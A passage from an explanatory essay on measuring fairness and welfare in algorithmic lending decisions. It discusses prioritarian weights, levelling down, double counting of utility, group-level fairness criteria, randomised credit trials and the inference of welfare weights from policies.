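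The prioritarian formula also gives more weight to each member of a smaller group, because it adds group averages without accounting for group size. If there are 900 better-off applicants and 100 poorer ones, each poorer applicant counts nine times as much as a better-off one even when k is 1, and 18 times as much when k is 2. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) avoids this problem by setting each group's weight equal to its share of the population unless society is averse to unequal opportunity.

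A more basic difficulty is deciding which group is worse off. Hertweck and colleagues count only what people gain or lose from the decision. With logarithmic utility and an approval rate of 60% in both groups, applicants with an income of 20,000 gain 0.038 on average and those with 60,000 gain 0.014. By this measure, the richer group is worst off, so maximin requires the bank to do more for it.

Priority for poor people therefore requires weights that depend on their overall position. To assess how medical care is shared among patients, *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) weights each patient's expected survival gain by socioeconomic rank, from 0.385 for the lowest to 0.048 for the highest, so the poorest patient's gain counts eight times as much as the richest patient's. This is a clear case of priority because the weights differ even when the gains are equal. But the weights depend only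 on rank, so they would be the same whether the richest patient earned twice as much as the poorest or a hundred times as much.

### The levelling-down objection

Only rule 4 makes the groups equal, but it leaves both worse off than rule 3 does. The levelling-down objection is that a change that harms some people and helps nobody cannot make things fairer. Philosophers developed this objection against equality as an ideal. It also applies to algorithms because enforcing a fairness criterion can make every group worse off, as Hu and Chen showed.

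Heidari and colleagues suggest maximin as a reply, since a disadvantaged group may care more about how well off it is than about how it compares with another group. Maximin departs from equality only when that helps the worst off, but it sets no limit on how much others can lose for that gain. Rule 3 gives the poorer group 0.5 more than rule 2 and the better-off group 2.5 less, and rule 3 would still be better under maximin if the better-off group lost 25.

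Sufficientarianism avoids levelling down for a different reason. It holds that equality has no value of its own once people have enough. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* recounts an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If each person got four units, everyone would die, while unequal shares could save eight. However, a sufficientarian bank that had brought both groups up to t would have no reason to care about any gap between them above t.

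Some egalitarians accept the objection's premise but reject its conclusion. G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as the best account of justice, even if it implies levelling down, but they allow that other values may outweigh it. On this view, rule 4 is more just than rule 3, but the bank may still be right to choose rule 3. The objection therefore doesn't count against equality as one consideration among several, though it does count against a fairness criterion that a bank must satisfy whatever the consequences.

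Baumann and colleagues propose another way out, demanding equality only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness requirement. (They write "better off", but only "worse off" would prevent levelling down.) This condition is too strong when resources are limited. If the bank would otherwise use rule 1, every alternative in the table leaves the better-off group with less, so the condition rules out all of them and the poorer group stays at 1.5.

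### Counting the same disadvantage twice

Utility and priority can represent the same fact about money. With logarithmic utility, a small sum g raises the utility of a person with income y by about g/y. If the bank gives everyone the same welfare weight, the total benefit of paying g₁ to someone who earns 20,000 and g₂ to someone who earns 60,000 is:

g₁/20,000 + g₂/60,000

Now suppose the bank measures benefits in money and gives each person a welfare weight of 1/income. The total is (1/20,000) × g₁ + (1/60,000) × g₂, which is the same expression. The two methods therefore rank policies identically when the amounts of money are small, and both count extra money three times as much for the poorer person.

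It is a mistake for the bank to calculate logarithmic utilities and then also multiply them by 1/income. A gain of g to someone with income y would then count for about g/y², so a person with a third of another's income would get 3 × 3 = 9 times the weight.

Giving more weight to the poorer borrower's utility can change the decision. Suppose the bank can save the poorer borrower 100 in fees or the richer one 500. The poorer borrower would gain 100/20,000 = 0.0050 in utility and the richer one 500/60,000 = 0.0083, so the richer borrower comes first. If the bank gives the poorer borrower's gain triple weight, it counts as 0.0150, and the poorer borrower comes first.

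The problem is not specific to the logarithm. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026) proves a general formula for weighted power means, a family of averages in which a parameter α below 1 makes low values count more. It implies that the weight on a small gain for population i, relative to population h, is:

(ρᵢ / ρₕ) × (uₕ / uᵢ)^(1 − α)

Here u is a population's current utility and ρ is the explicit weight someone has assigned to that population. Suppose population i has a quarter of population h's utility and α is 0.5. The curve alone makes i's gains count 4^0.5 = 2 times as much as h's. If someone also sets ρᵢ to three times ρₕ, i's gains count six times as much.

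A high weight can be justified, because a prioritarian may believe both that money benefits poor people more and that benefits to them matter more. For small sums, applying a weight of 1/income for each belief is equivalent to replacing the logarithm with −1/income, the steeper curve from the earlier comparison of two borrowers. A bank can defend a ninefold weight if it holds both beliefs, but not if it has counted one of them twice.

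To find out which is the case, one can ask the people who chose the welfare weights whether the same gain in utility is equally important for a poor borrower and a richer one. If so, the utility function already includes their concern for the poor, and the welfare weights should be equal. The question is especially important when the weights come from elsewhere, such as past policies, because those weights may apply to money rather than utility.

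### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls argued that people should choose the rules of their society as if from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing what position they would occupy. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend maximising average utility. The thought experiment offers a way to derive a welfare weight instead of picking one, because people who might turn out to be among the worst off have a self-interested reason to care about them.

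Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, apply the idea to predictive models. They imagine someone who dislikes risk and has an equal chance of being any of the people a model assesses. They score the model by the average of b^α across those people, where b is the benefit each person receives and α is between 0 and 1. A lower α means the imagined person dislikes risk more.

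They illustrate this with four models and five people. The table lists the benefits in their example and the scores for α = 0.5.

| Model | Benefits | Average benefit | Score | Lowest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.8 |
| L | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.884 | 0.5 |
| M | 1 for everyone | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| N | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.78 |

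When two models have the same average, the more equal one scores higher, so K beats L and M beats N. But N also beats K, which is perfectly equal, because four of the five people are clearly better off under N and the fifth loses only 0.02. A measure of inequality alone would rank K above N.

K is also the best option under maximin, because its lowest benefit is higher. Rawls favoured maximin, so the veil does not determine how much priority the worst off should get. That depends on how much risk the imagined person would accept. In this example, the person would have to be extremely cautious to agree with maximin, with an α of about −64.

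The form of the score follows from a few conditions on social welfare. Welfare must rise if everyone gains. The ranking of outcomes must not depend on people whose benefits do not change or on who receives which benefit, and it must stay the same if all benefits are multiplied by the same number. Together with continuity, these conditions leave only sums of b^α for positive α, ln(b) for α = 0 and −b^α for negative α. The logarithm from the income example is the case α = 0.

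The condition that it must not matter who receives which benefit rules out a separate weight for poor people or for any social group. Priority depends only on the benefit b, which in the paper's experiments depends only on the prediction and the true outcome. A rich applicant who receives a low benefit therefore gets priority over a poor applicant who receives a high one. The benefit function may include other facts about a person, such as income. But if b is already a logarithmic utility, raising it to the power α adds a second curve, and the problem of double counting returns.

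The experiments also use a benefit function that would be wrong for loans. On the COMPAS data, a person receives 0 for an undeserved unfavourable prediction, 1 for a correct one and 1.5 for an undeserved favourable one. In lending, these values would make getting a loan and defaulting on it the best outcome for an applicant. Welfare is highest when everyone receives a favourable decision, so Heidari and colleagues use it as a constraint, training the most accurate model that keeps welfare at or above a minimum, τ.

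Raising τ reduced both inequality between individuals and the differences in error rates between racial groups, but it also made the models less accurate. The gap in false negatives disappeared only when everyone received a prediction at least as favourable as their true outcome. Equalising error rates this way is easy if mistakes in a person's favour are harmless, but not if they lead to ruinous loans.

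The whole approach also faces the philosophical objection that people's willingness to gamble with their own prospects does not entitle them to impose the losses on someone else. Behind the veil, the same person bears the risk and enjoys the possible gain, whereas in real lending some people get the gains and others the losses.

### Two kinds of objective

A bank that satisfies a standard fairness criterion usually treats it as a constraint while pursuing another goal, such as accuracy. A social welfare function instead adds up everyone's utility, perhaps with extra weight for the worst off. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, ask whether someone behind a veil of ignorance could have chosen the constraint.

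In their example, a population consists of two equally large groups, and a hospital knows only which group each patient belongs to. In group 1, 80% of patients need treatment, compared with 20% in group 0. A patient's utility is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The hospital maximises social welfare by treating everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, which gives both groups an average utility of 0.8.

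This policy violates equalized odds, because patients who need treatment always get it in group 1 and never in group 0. Since the hospital knows only the group, it can satisfy equalized odds only by treating the same share, q, of both groups. The average utilities are then:

group 1: 0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q)

group 0: 0.2 × q + 0.8 × (1 − q)

These always add up to 1, so the average across the population falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If q is 0.5, both groups have 0.5. If q is 1, group 1 stays at 0.8 and group 0 has 0.2. No value of q makes either group better off than before.

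Liang and Lu prove that the conflict is general. They consider statistical parity, equalized odds, and equal false positive or false negative rates, each combined with any measure of accuracy. For every such combination and every social welfare function of their type, the two approaches lead to different policies in at least one population. The proof requires that the favourable decision is better for some people and worse for others, as in lending if default leaves a borrower worse off than a refusal.

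The result does not show that the approaches often disagree, because the proof uses populations in which the decision maker knows only each person's group, while a bank knows much more. Liang and Lu also note that if most people in both groups needed treatment, the hospital could satisfy both approaches by treating everyone. In the example, the policy that maximises welfare gives both groups the same utility, so welfare conflicts with equal rates but not with equality as such.

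Liang and Lu conclude that fairness criteria may still be sound but need a justification other than the veil of ignorance. One candidate would be Kuppler and colleagues' view that unequal errors are a defect in the prediction, whatever their effect on welfare.

Liang and Lu also propose an objective that includes both approaches:

φ(E[v]) − h

Here v is the accuracy or utility of a decision, φ is an increasing function and h is a penalty for unfairness. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero if both groups have the same distribution of decisions and characteristics. If h is infinite whenever a policy violates equalized odds, the result is the usual constraint. The result is a social welfare function if v is utility, φ is concave (meaning that it flattens as utility rises) and h has this form:

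h = φ(average utility of the groups) − average of φ(utility of each group)

Suppose φ is the square root and two equally large groups have utilities of 1 and 3. Their average is 2, so h = √2 − (√1 + √3)/2 = 1.414 − 1.366 = 0.048. If both groups had a utility of 2, h would be 0.

Many penalties fall between these cases, and some allow levelling down. Suppose the bank from the earlier table maximises the average utility of the two groups minus λ times the gap between them. Rule 3 scores 3.75 − 0.5λ and rule 4 scores 2.5. If λ is above 2.5, the bank chooses rule 4 and makes both groups worse off than under rule 3. The penalty that produces a social welfare function never has this effect, because φ rises whenever a group's utility does. Combining the approaches makes the choice of penalty explicit, but one still has to argue for a particular h.

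### From individuals to groups

Most theories of justice concern individuals, but the formulas for the four patterns compare group averages. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* argues that replacing "individual" with "group" can turn a theory into its opposite.

The problem with using group averages is easiest to see with sufficientarianism. Suppose people need a utility of 10 to live decently. In one group of 100, 95 people have 10.1 and 5 have 0. In another, 95 have 9.9 and 5 have 30. The averages are 9.6 and 10.9, so only the second group meets the threshold on average, although 95 of its members have too little. A test that follows the theory would compare the share of people in each group who reach the threshold.

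Maximin has a similar problem. Maximising the average of the worst-off group ignores the poorest individuals if they belong to a group that is well off on average. This criticism applies equally to the maximin measure of Heidari and colleagues and to the group formulas that Hertweck, Heitz and Loi published with Baumann before writing *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*

They now assign different tasks to the individual and group levels. A theory of justice describes the ideal distribution among individuals, which no real system achieves. Group fairness criteria test whether departures from that ideal disadvantage one group more than another. A bank that decided by tossing a coin would pass the group test, since neither group would fare worse on average, but it would not treat equally deserving individuals alike.

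Maximin can also miss unfairness between groups. In one of their examples, six people earn hourly wages of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Maximin depends only on the lowest wage, not on who earns it, so it cannot detect the problem if the three lowest wages all go to members of a marginalised group that is as talented and motivated as the rest. To find such patterns, they suggest comparing the average utility of the worst-off 5% in each group, or checking whether each group's members are equally likely to be in the worst-off 5% overall.

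Equalising group averages can increase inequality among individuals. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, use measures of inequality that split into a part between groups and a part within them. Suppose everyone in one group has a benefit of 6 and everyone in another, equally large group has 4. One of their indices is then 0.02. Now suppose everyone in the first group has 5, while half of the second group has 10 and the other half 0. Both groups average 5, but the index rises to 0.25. Speicher and colleagues found that, in practice, existing methods for removing differences between groups could lead to more overall inequality than ordinary models that ignore fairness.

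Rawls is a partial exception to the focus on individuals, because he applied maximin to the average prospects of social classes. Members of a class have similar incomes by definition, so an average describes them better than it describes all women or members of an ethnic group. An audit that compares income bands is therefore less likely to overlook poor people than one that compares men and women, although income leaves out savings and dependants.

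## Where do the numbers in a utility function come from?

The poorer group in the lending example gains from 30 more approvals if a default lowers a borrower's utility by 5, but loses if the drop is 10. Baumann chose those weights for illustration. An auditor judging a real bank needs better grounds for them. The weights can come from people's considered judgements, from an existing unit such as money, from the measured effects of real loans, or from the priorities implicit in past policy.

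### Asking the people concerned

Hertweck and colleagues break the design of a fairness measure into six choices: how to measure the decision maker's utility, how to measure the decision subjects' utility, which groups to compare, which people have equal claims, which pattern of justice to pursue, and how much of the decision maker's utility to give up for it. They suggest that a bank put the questions about fairness to representatives of its applicants and to experts. Separating the choices is useful because they require different knowledge. For example, a debt adviser knows what happens to people after a default but has no special authority on whether defaulters have a claim to a loan.

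Experts have a role because Hertweck and colleagues define utility as what people have reason to desire, and people can be wrong about that. Someone who has never defaulted may not realise how hard it is to borrow after a default. But this definition also lets experts overrule the people affected, and Hertweck and colleagues concede that the resulting weights may not match those people's own preferences.

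Measuring how bad a default is requires a scale, so Hertweck and colleagues fix two reference points. Refusing someone who would have defaulted is worth 0, and a repaid loan is worth 1. On this scale, the −5 for a default in the lending matrix becomes −0.5, and the −1 for refusing a reliable applicant becomes −0.1. The representatives then only have to judge proportions, such as whether a default is half as bad as a repaid loan is good.

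Health economists often ask about gambles instead, and the same method would work for loans. Suppose the representatives accept all the weights in the lending matrix (+10, −1 and 0) except the one for default. They then state the probability of repayment above which an applicant should want the loan. If this break-even probability is b, the weight for default is −11 × b / (1 − b).

| Break-even probability | Implied cost of a default |
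|---|---|
| 0.31 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 44 |
| 0.90 | 99 |

Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the cost, but few people could say confidently which they meant. Hertweck and colleagues say they only sketch how to obtain the weights and that a practical method still needs to be developed.

### Using an existing unit

Money is the easiest unit to use because fees, interest and lost deposits appear in people's accounts. It also gives everyone the same scale. But amounts of money don't reflect diminishing marginal utility unless the auditor applies a curve such as the logarithm, and they leave out harms such as anxiety about debt.

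Healthy life-years count a year of full health equally, whoever lives it. That is a moral position, though a widely shared one. The unit also depends on asking people, because the figures for how much health a disease takes away come from surveys in which people compare conditions.

A utility measured in a convenient unit may also reflect the wrong person's interests. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, compare six algorithms on the German credit dataset, which comes with a table of costs for the lender: 5 for lending to a bad risk, 1 for refusing a good one and 0 for a correct decision. They assume that the applicant has the same incentives as the lender and use the negatives of these costs as the applicant's utilities. A borrower who repays a loan then has a utility of 0, the same as an applicant who was rightly refused.

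Blandin and Kash count any utility of −1 or more as a good result, which includes everything except a default. By this measure, a bank that refused every applicant would be perfectly fair, since nobody could default. They find that the algorithms that cost the lender less are also fairer, so there is no need to trade cost against fairness. This is much less surprising given that the borrower's utility is a copy of the lender's.

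### Measuring what loans do to borrowers

Banks choose safer applicants, so comparing people who got a loan with people who did not cannot show the loan's effect. A randomised trial avoids this problem by deciding some approvals at random.

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, persuaded a South African lender to run such a trial in 2004. The lender made four-month loans to low-income workers at an annual rate of 200%. Its staff rejected about half of roughly 3,000 new applicants and marked 787 of the rejected as borderline. Software then randomly selected 325 of these for loan officers to approve. The officers, whose pay depended partly on repayment, approved 53% of them. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared all the selected applicants with all the borderline applicants who were not selected, and estimated that the effect on those who received a loan was about twice the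 difference between the two groups. An independent firm surveyed 626 of the households six to twelve months later.

| Outcome | Effect of being picked |
|---|---|
| Applicant has a job | 11 percentage points more likely |
| Household is above the poverty line | 7.4 points more likely |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past month | 5.8 points less likely |
| Applicant's stress score | 8% higher |

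All the applicants had a job when they applied. Many borrowers spent the money on transport, and Karlan and Zinman think the loans helped people get to work and so keep their jobs. The lending matrix puts the harm of a refusal at only −1, on the assumption that another bank will lend. In the trial, though, the applicants picked for approval ended up with 28% more loans in total than the others, so those turned down did not simply borrow the same amount elsewhere.

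In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) tested much smaller loans in Nigeria. People request these loans on their phones and usually have to repay them within 28 days, at 15% to 22% interest a month. The lender automatically approved a random half of 46,937 applicants, whatever their credit score, and applied its usual threshold to the rest. It also varied the size of the first loan at random, from about $3 to $35.

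After about three months, the researchers surveyed 1,618 people. Among applicants whom the lender would normally have refused, automatic approval raised an index of life satisfaction and freedom from depression by 0.28 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's scores vary). This is more than cash transfers typically achieve. Approval had no significant effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with emergencies, and larger loans did no more good than smaller ones. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), reports the same pattern for well-being. However, only a small fraction of the applicants answered the survey, and borrowers had yet to repay 46% of the credit they had received, so some of the costs were still to come.

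Neither trial supports the view that expensive loans to risky applicants are usually ruinous. Robinson, Park and Blumenstock (2022) reviewed the research on digital credit and found little evidence of consistent benefits, but no study that found statistically significant harm. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2022) found no negative effect on the financial well-being of borrowers in Malawi, even though most of them repaid late and paid high fees.

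### From measured effects to weights

The South African loans improved people's finances but may have worsened their mental health. The evidence on mental health is mixed. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, symptoms of depression fell among men even though stress rose. The Nigerian loans improved mental health but had no measurable effect on finances. To combine several effects into one utility, someone has to decide how much each matters.

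Karlan and Zinman give every outcome equal weight and find a small average improvement of 0.07 standard deviations, but which weighting is right cannot be determined from the trial. In three of their categories, the effects were +0.19 for work and income, +0.12 for food and −0.15 for mental health. With equal weights, these three average +0.05. If mental health counts four times as much as each of the others, the average is (0.19 + 0.12 − 4 × 0.15) / 6 = −0.05.

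Trials also measure only the average gain from an approval. That average combines the benefit to borrowers who repay with the harm to those who default, so it does not reveal the four weights of the utility matrix.

In South Africa, 71.5% of the borderline borrowers repaid in full. Suppose borderline borrowers gained 1 unit on average. Those who repaid may have gained 1.4 each while defaulters lost nothing, or they may have gained 5.4 each while defaulters lost 10. Comparing the two groups after the loan does not show how much the loan helped or harmed each one, since many people default because they have lost a job and would have been badly off without the loan too.

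With two groups of applicants, one could solve for both the benefit of a repaid loan and the harm of a default. If people with a 90% chance of repaying gain 8 on average and people with a 60% chance gain 2, then the benefit is 10 and the harm is 10. This assumes that both groups value each outcome equally. In the Nigerian trial, people with low credit scores appeared to gain more from approval than people with high ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. If both groups valued the outcomes equally, that could happen only if defaulting were better for borrowers than repaying. More likely, people with low scores needed the money more.

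An auditor may not need the four weights. To judge whether a bank should approve more people in some income band, the auditor needs only the average gain from an approval for borderline applicants in that band, which a large enough trial can measure directly. The result would hold only for the terms of the lender studied. The Nigerian lender, for example, charged no late fees and punished default only by refusing further loans, whereas the South African one could take defaulters to court and collect from their wages. Researchers now expect such differences. CGAP's *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit* (2026), a synthesis of 405 studies, examines which borrowers credit helps, and under what conditions, rather than whether credit works.

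### Inferring weights from a policy

Governments decide who receives scarce help, and their choices imply something about how much they value different people. Suppose a government gives two households the same priority for a programme, though one would gain 2 units from it and the other 3. If the government aims to do the most good, it must value each unit of the first household's gain 1.5 times as much as each unit of the second's.

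Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turn this idea into a statistical method and apply it to Progresa, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. They assume that the programme ranks households by:

welfare weight × (value of the measured effects + value of receiving the money at all)

Progresa started in 320 randomly chosen villages and reached 186 others later, so the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then searched for the weights that best explain how the programme's poverty score ranked 7,767 households. For comparison, they surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023. Respondents repeatedly chose which of two households should receive help, and the point at which they switched showed how they valued one relative to the other.

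| | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied welfare weight, 1999 | Implied welfare weight, 2003 | Residents' welfare weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | +0.61 | −0.17 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Higher income (per log unit) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each additional member | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Head completed middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

A positive number means more priority or a higher weight. The original programme ranked indigenous households much higher than others, but these households also gained far more from the money. Once the method accounts for this larger benefit, the programme seems to have given slightly less weight to a given gain when it went to an indigenous household. A revised score in 2003 reversed the sign. The example separates two of the roles that disadvantage can play. It can mean that a household benefits more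 from the money, and it can be a reason to give that household priority.

The negative sign depends on how consumption is measured. Björkegren and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, so an extra peso counts for more in a poor household. When they use plain pesos instead, the implied weight on indigenous households becomes positive. The likely reason is the one behind double counting: with plain pesos, the utility function no longer gives priority to the poor, so that priority has to appear in the welfare weight. An inferred weight can therefore be interpreted only alongside the utility function used to infer it.

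The method also needs some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much the government values it. Björkegren and colleagues use details of the household's composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials cared about those details, the estimates would be wrong. And if officials favoured an ethnic group but the analyst left ethnicity out, the estimates might instead show a preference for an income level that is common in that group.

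Even accurate estimates show only the values implied by a policy, or those its designers would have held if they had known its effects, and not whether those values were right. Weights inferred from a bank's past approvals therefore can't establish that its decisions are fair. Those approvals mostly reflect the bank's interest in profit, so the weights would repeat its own view of its applicants and make its decisions look fair. Inferred weights are more useful for exposing values than for justifying them. Mexicans who learned what values the 1999 score implied, for example, could object that they would have chosen different ones.

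### The applicants a bank turns away

Even with agreed weights, an auditor cannot calculate a group's average utility from a bank's records, because the records do not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. For the same reason, the auditor cannot check equality of opportunity from those records.

The South African trial filled part of this gap by lending to people the lender had rejected. Of those borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 whom the lender had approved normally. Most of the borderline rejections were therefore mistakes if the aim was to find people who would repay.

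These figures also bound the lender's true positive rate. About 1,073 of the approved applicants repaid. If 71.5% of the 787 borderline applicants would also have repaid, that adds 563 reliable people whom the lender normally refuses. Nothing is known about the other 705, whom staff considered clearly unsuitable. If none of them would have repaid, the lender approved 1,073 of 1,636 reliable applicants, or 66%, and if all of them would have, it approved 46%. The range would be wider without the assumption about the borderline group, since the loan officers probably picked its safest members.

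An auditor who reports such a range is more honest than one who lets a model fill in the missing repayments, because a model trained only on approved borrowers has no examples of the rejected applicants whose repayments it must predict.

### When a prediction makes itself true

So far, Y has been a fact about a person that the decision does not change, but a decision can affect Y. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which may cause the applicant to default.

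Blandin and Kash show how a system can exploit this to satisfy equality of opportunity. They adapt an example by Imai and Jiang in which a judge uses predictions to release or detain 1,000 people, half from a minority and half from a majority. The favourable decision is release, and Y = 1 means the person does not reoffend.

| Type | Reoffends | Minority: released / detained | Majority: released / detained |
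|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Never | 160 / 40 | 160 / 40 |
| Backlash | Only if detained | 20 / 40 | 20 / 20 |
| Preventable | Only if released | 10 / 80 | 80 / 80 |
| Dangerous | In either case | 30 / 120 | 20 / 80 |

Equality of opportunity requires equal release rates across groups among the people who do not in fact reoffend. Each group has 300 such people: the 200 safe people, the 20 backlash people whom the judge released and the 80 preventable people whom the judge detained. The judge released 180 of the 300, or 60%, in both groups, so the system passes.

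But the judge detained 40 backlash-type people from the minority and only 20 from the majority. Detention caused these people to reoffend, which removed them from the comparison. The criterion therefore misses more of a judge's mistakes when the judge wrongly detains more people of this type.

Blandin and Kash therefore ask what would have happened under other decisions. A person is qualified, written Q = 1, if some available decision rule would give them a utility of at least t at an acceptable cost to the decision maker. Their version of equality of opportunity is:

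P(U ≥ t ∣ Q = 1, A = 0) = P(U ≥ t ∣ Q = 1, A = 1)

Here a person is qualified if they would not reoffend if released. This includes everyone of the safe and backlash types, whether or not the judge released them. The judge released 180 of 260 qualified people in the minority (69%) and 180 of 240 in the majority (75%). The system fails because these rates differ.

This test needs only the totals for each group. It does not require knowing each person's type, which is impossible because a detained person who does not reoffend could be safe or preventable. If a court released a random sample from each group, it would learn that 52% of the minority and 48% of the majority do not reoffend after release. Those rates give the 260 and 240, and the records already contain the 180. Few courts would agree to release people at random, but the two credit trials used much the same method with loans. Where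 a trial is not feasible, Blandin and Kash suggest estimating the effects of decisions from existing data with statistical methods that depend on stronger assumptions.

The definition does not specify which decision rules count as available. Suppose an applicant would default on the bank's standard loan but repay one with half the interest, at a small profit for the bank. The applicant is qualified, and the bank owes an explanation for the refusal, only if the bank has to consider loans cheaper than its standard one. This makes the test more demanding than equality of opportunity, and it gives a bank a reason to insist that it has few options.

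### Is one person's 10 the same as another's?

Averaging people's utilities assumes that they share a scale. Many economists doubt that they do, and the gamble described above shows why. An applicant's break-even probability stays the same if all four of their weights are multiplied by ten. Their choices therefore reveal how they rank a loan, a default and a refusal, but not whether any of these matters more to them than to somebody else. The comparison between a poorer and a richer borrower depends on how much the same outcome matters to each.

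Envy-freeness avoids comparing one group's utilities with another's. The idea comes from the economics of dividing goods, where it requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. It is useless for loans when applied to individuals, because everyone who wants a loan would have to get the same answer. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah therefore apply it to groups in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*. A group is free of envy if its members, by their own utilities, are on average at least as well off with the decisions they received as they would be with the other group's.

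In the lending example, the poorer group's average utility is 2.62 with Baumann's weights. To test for envy, one gives its members the better-off group's decisions, regardless of who would repay. Each then has a 70% chance of a loan, and half of them would repay it:

0.7 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5) + 0.3 × (0.5 × −1) = 1.60

This is less than 2.62, so the poorer group does not envy the better-off group, although it received far fewer loans. Its own approvals went mostly to people who could repay, and the exchange would distribute them without regard to who could repay. The better-off group has an average of 5.78 and would get 2.32 from the poorer group's decisions, so it feels no envy either. The bank passes the test even though the better-off group gains more than twice as much as the poorer one, because the test never compares one group's utility with the other's.

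An earlier version by Zafar and colleagues exchanges the rules instead of the decisions. Each group has its own rule, and its members must be at least as well off under it as under the other group's rule. This keeps the link between approvals and repayment, but a bank that uses one rule for everybody passes automatically, however badly that rule serves one group. Hossain and colleagues point out another loophole: the favoured group's rule could refuse everyone whose data show that they belong to the other group. Members of that other group would then have no reason to want the rule, so the bank would pass.

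Group envy-freeness still requires some comparisons between people, because it averages utilities within a group. Hossain and colleagues make those utilities comparable by scaling each person's so that they add up to 1. If a refusal is worth 0 to everyone, an approval is worth 1 both to someone who would otherwise lose their home and to someone who wants a holiday.

Hossain and colleagues reply to the original objection that utilities in machine learning often have a natural common scale, such as money or the chance of getting what one wants. That answers the technical problem, but comparing amounts of money doesn't show how much they matter to the people involved. A better reply is that people constantly compare each other's gains and losses, often with good reason. Nobody needs an exact scale to know that losing a home is worse for one person than filling in another form is for someone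 else. An auditor can use comparisons as clear as this one and treat the rest as uncertain.

### Choosing the weights to get the verdict

A bank that wants to look fair can search for weights that make it look fair. With the same weights for both groups, the better-off group averages 5.78 and the poorer one 2.62. But the bank might argue that a repaid loan does a poorer borrower twice as much good, and raise that group's weight for repayment from 10 to 20. The poorer group's average becomes 0.32 × 20 − 0.08 × 5 − 0.18 × 1 = 5.82, and the gap disappears without any additional loans. The argument is plausible, but it increases only the benefit of repaying for poorer people and leaves the harm of a default or a refusal unchanged.

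Well-meaning choices about what counts as a benefit can also change the verdict on fairness. Blandin and Kash compare two maps that divide Chicago into 50 electoral wards. If the benefit is living in a ward where one's own racial group is the majority, one map appears fairer. But turnout in the 2020 election was 54% among Hispanic residents and 71% among white residents. At those rates, Hispanic voters would cast only about 45% of the votes in a ward whose eligible voters are 52% Hispanic and 48% white. When Blandin and Kash count expected votes instead of residents, Hispanic residents are much less likely than the others to live in a ward that their group can win.

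Sensitivity analysis offers some protection. The auditor repeats the calculation with many plausible weights and reports which conclusions survive. Suppose that, in both groups, a repaid loan is worth 10, a default costs d and refusing a reliable applicant costs r. The gap between the groups in the lending example is then:

3.1 + 0.01 × d + 0.01 × r

The gap is at least 3.1 however harmful defaults and refusals are, so the finding that the poorer group benefits less is secure as long as the two groups have the same weights. Whether 30 more approvals would help that group is far less certain:

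| Change in the poorer group's average | Default costs 5 | Default costs 10 | Default costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a reliable applicant costs 1 | +0.42 | −0.48 | −2.28 |
| Refusing a reliable applicant costs 8 | +1.26 | +0.36 | −1.44 |

The auditor can use the table to decide what to find out next. If the harm of a default is above 12, the extra loans do harm in both rows, and if it is below 7.3, they help in both. The harm of a refusal affects whether they help only when the harm of a default is between those values. Fadina and Schmidt's limit on the utility gap, 3εK, serves a similar purpose by covering every set of weights up to a given size.

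A bank can also manipulate the range of weights by leaving out values that would make it look bad. Publishing the weights before anyone has seen the results makes this harder. Björkegren and colleagues did something similar in Nigeria when they registered their main outcomes and analysis in advance. A regulator could also set one range for all lenders.

Another weakness is that experts and companies have no special right to decide what matters, which public deliberation addresses. Hertweck and colleagues cite the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who considers the choice of a fairness measure political and wants to make it democratic. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the researchers who studied Progresa, recommends "value audits" that citizens' groups could carry out without official permission and present at public hearings. Blandin and Kash welcome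 disagreement about utilities, because it separates the question of how a decision affects people from that of what is fair.

If the programme had followed the values residents expressed in the Mexican survey, it would have given indigenous households far more priority, 2.29 instead of 0.61 on the scale of the ranking. The change would have mattered a great deal to the families who gained or lost a place, but average consumption would have risen by only about 1%, and the average number of days children were ill would have fallen by less than 2%.

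Deliberation has its own bias, because the people who take part may have little in common with the people affected. People who have defaulted are unlikely to volunteer for a hearing about loans, and a majority can give too little weight to a minority's losses. Public meetings are also a poor way to measure how much a default harms someone, which is better done with trials and surveys.

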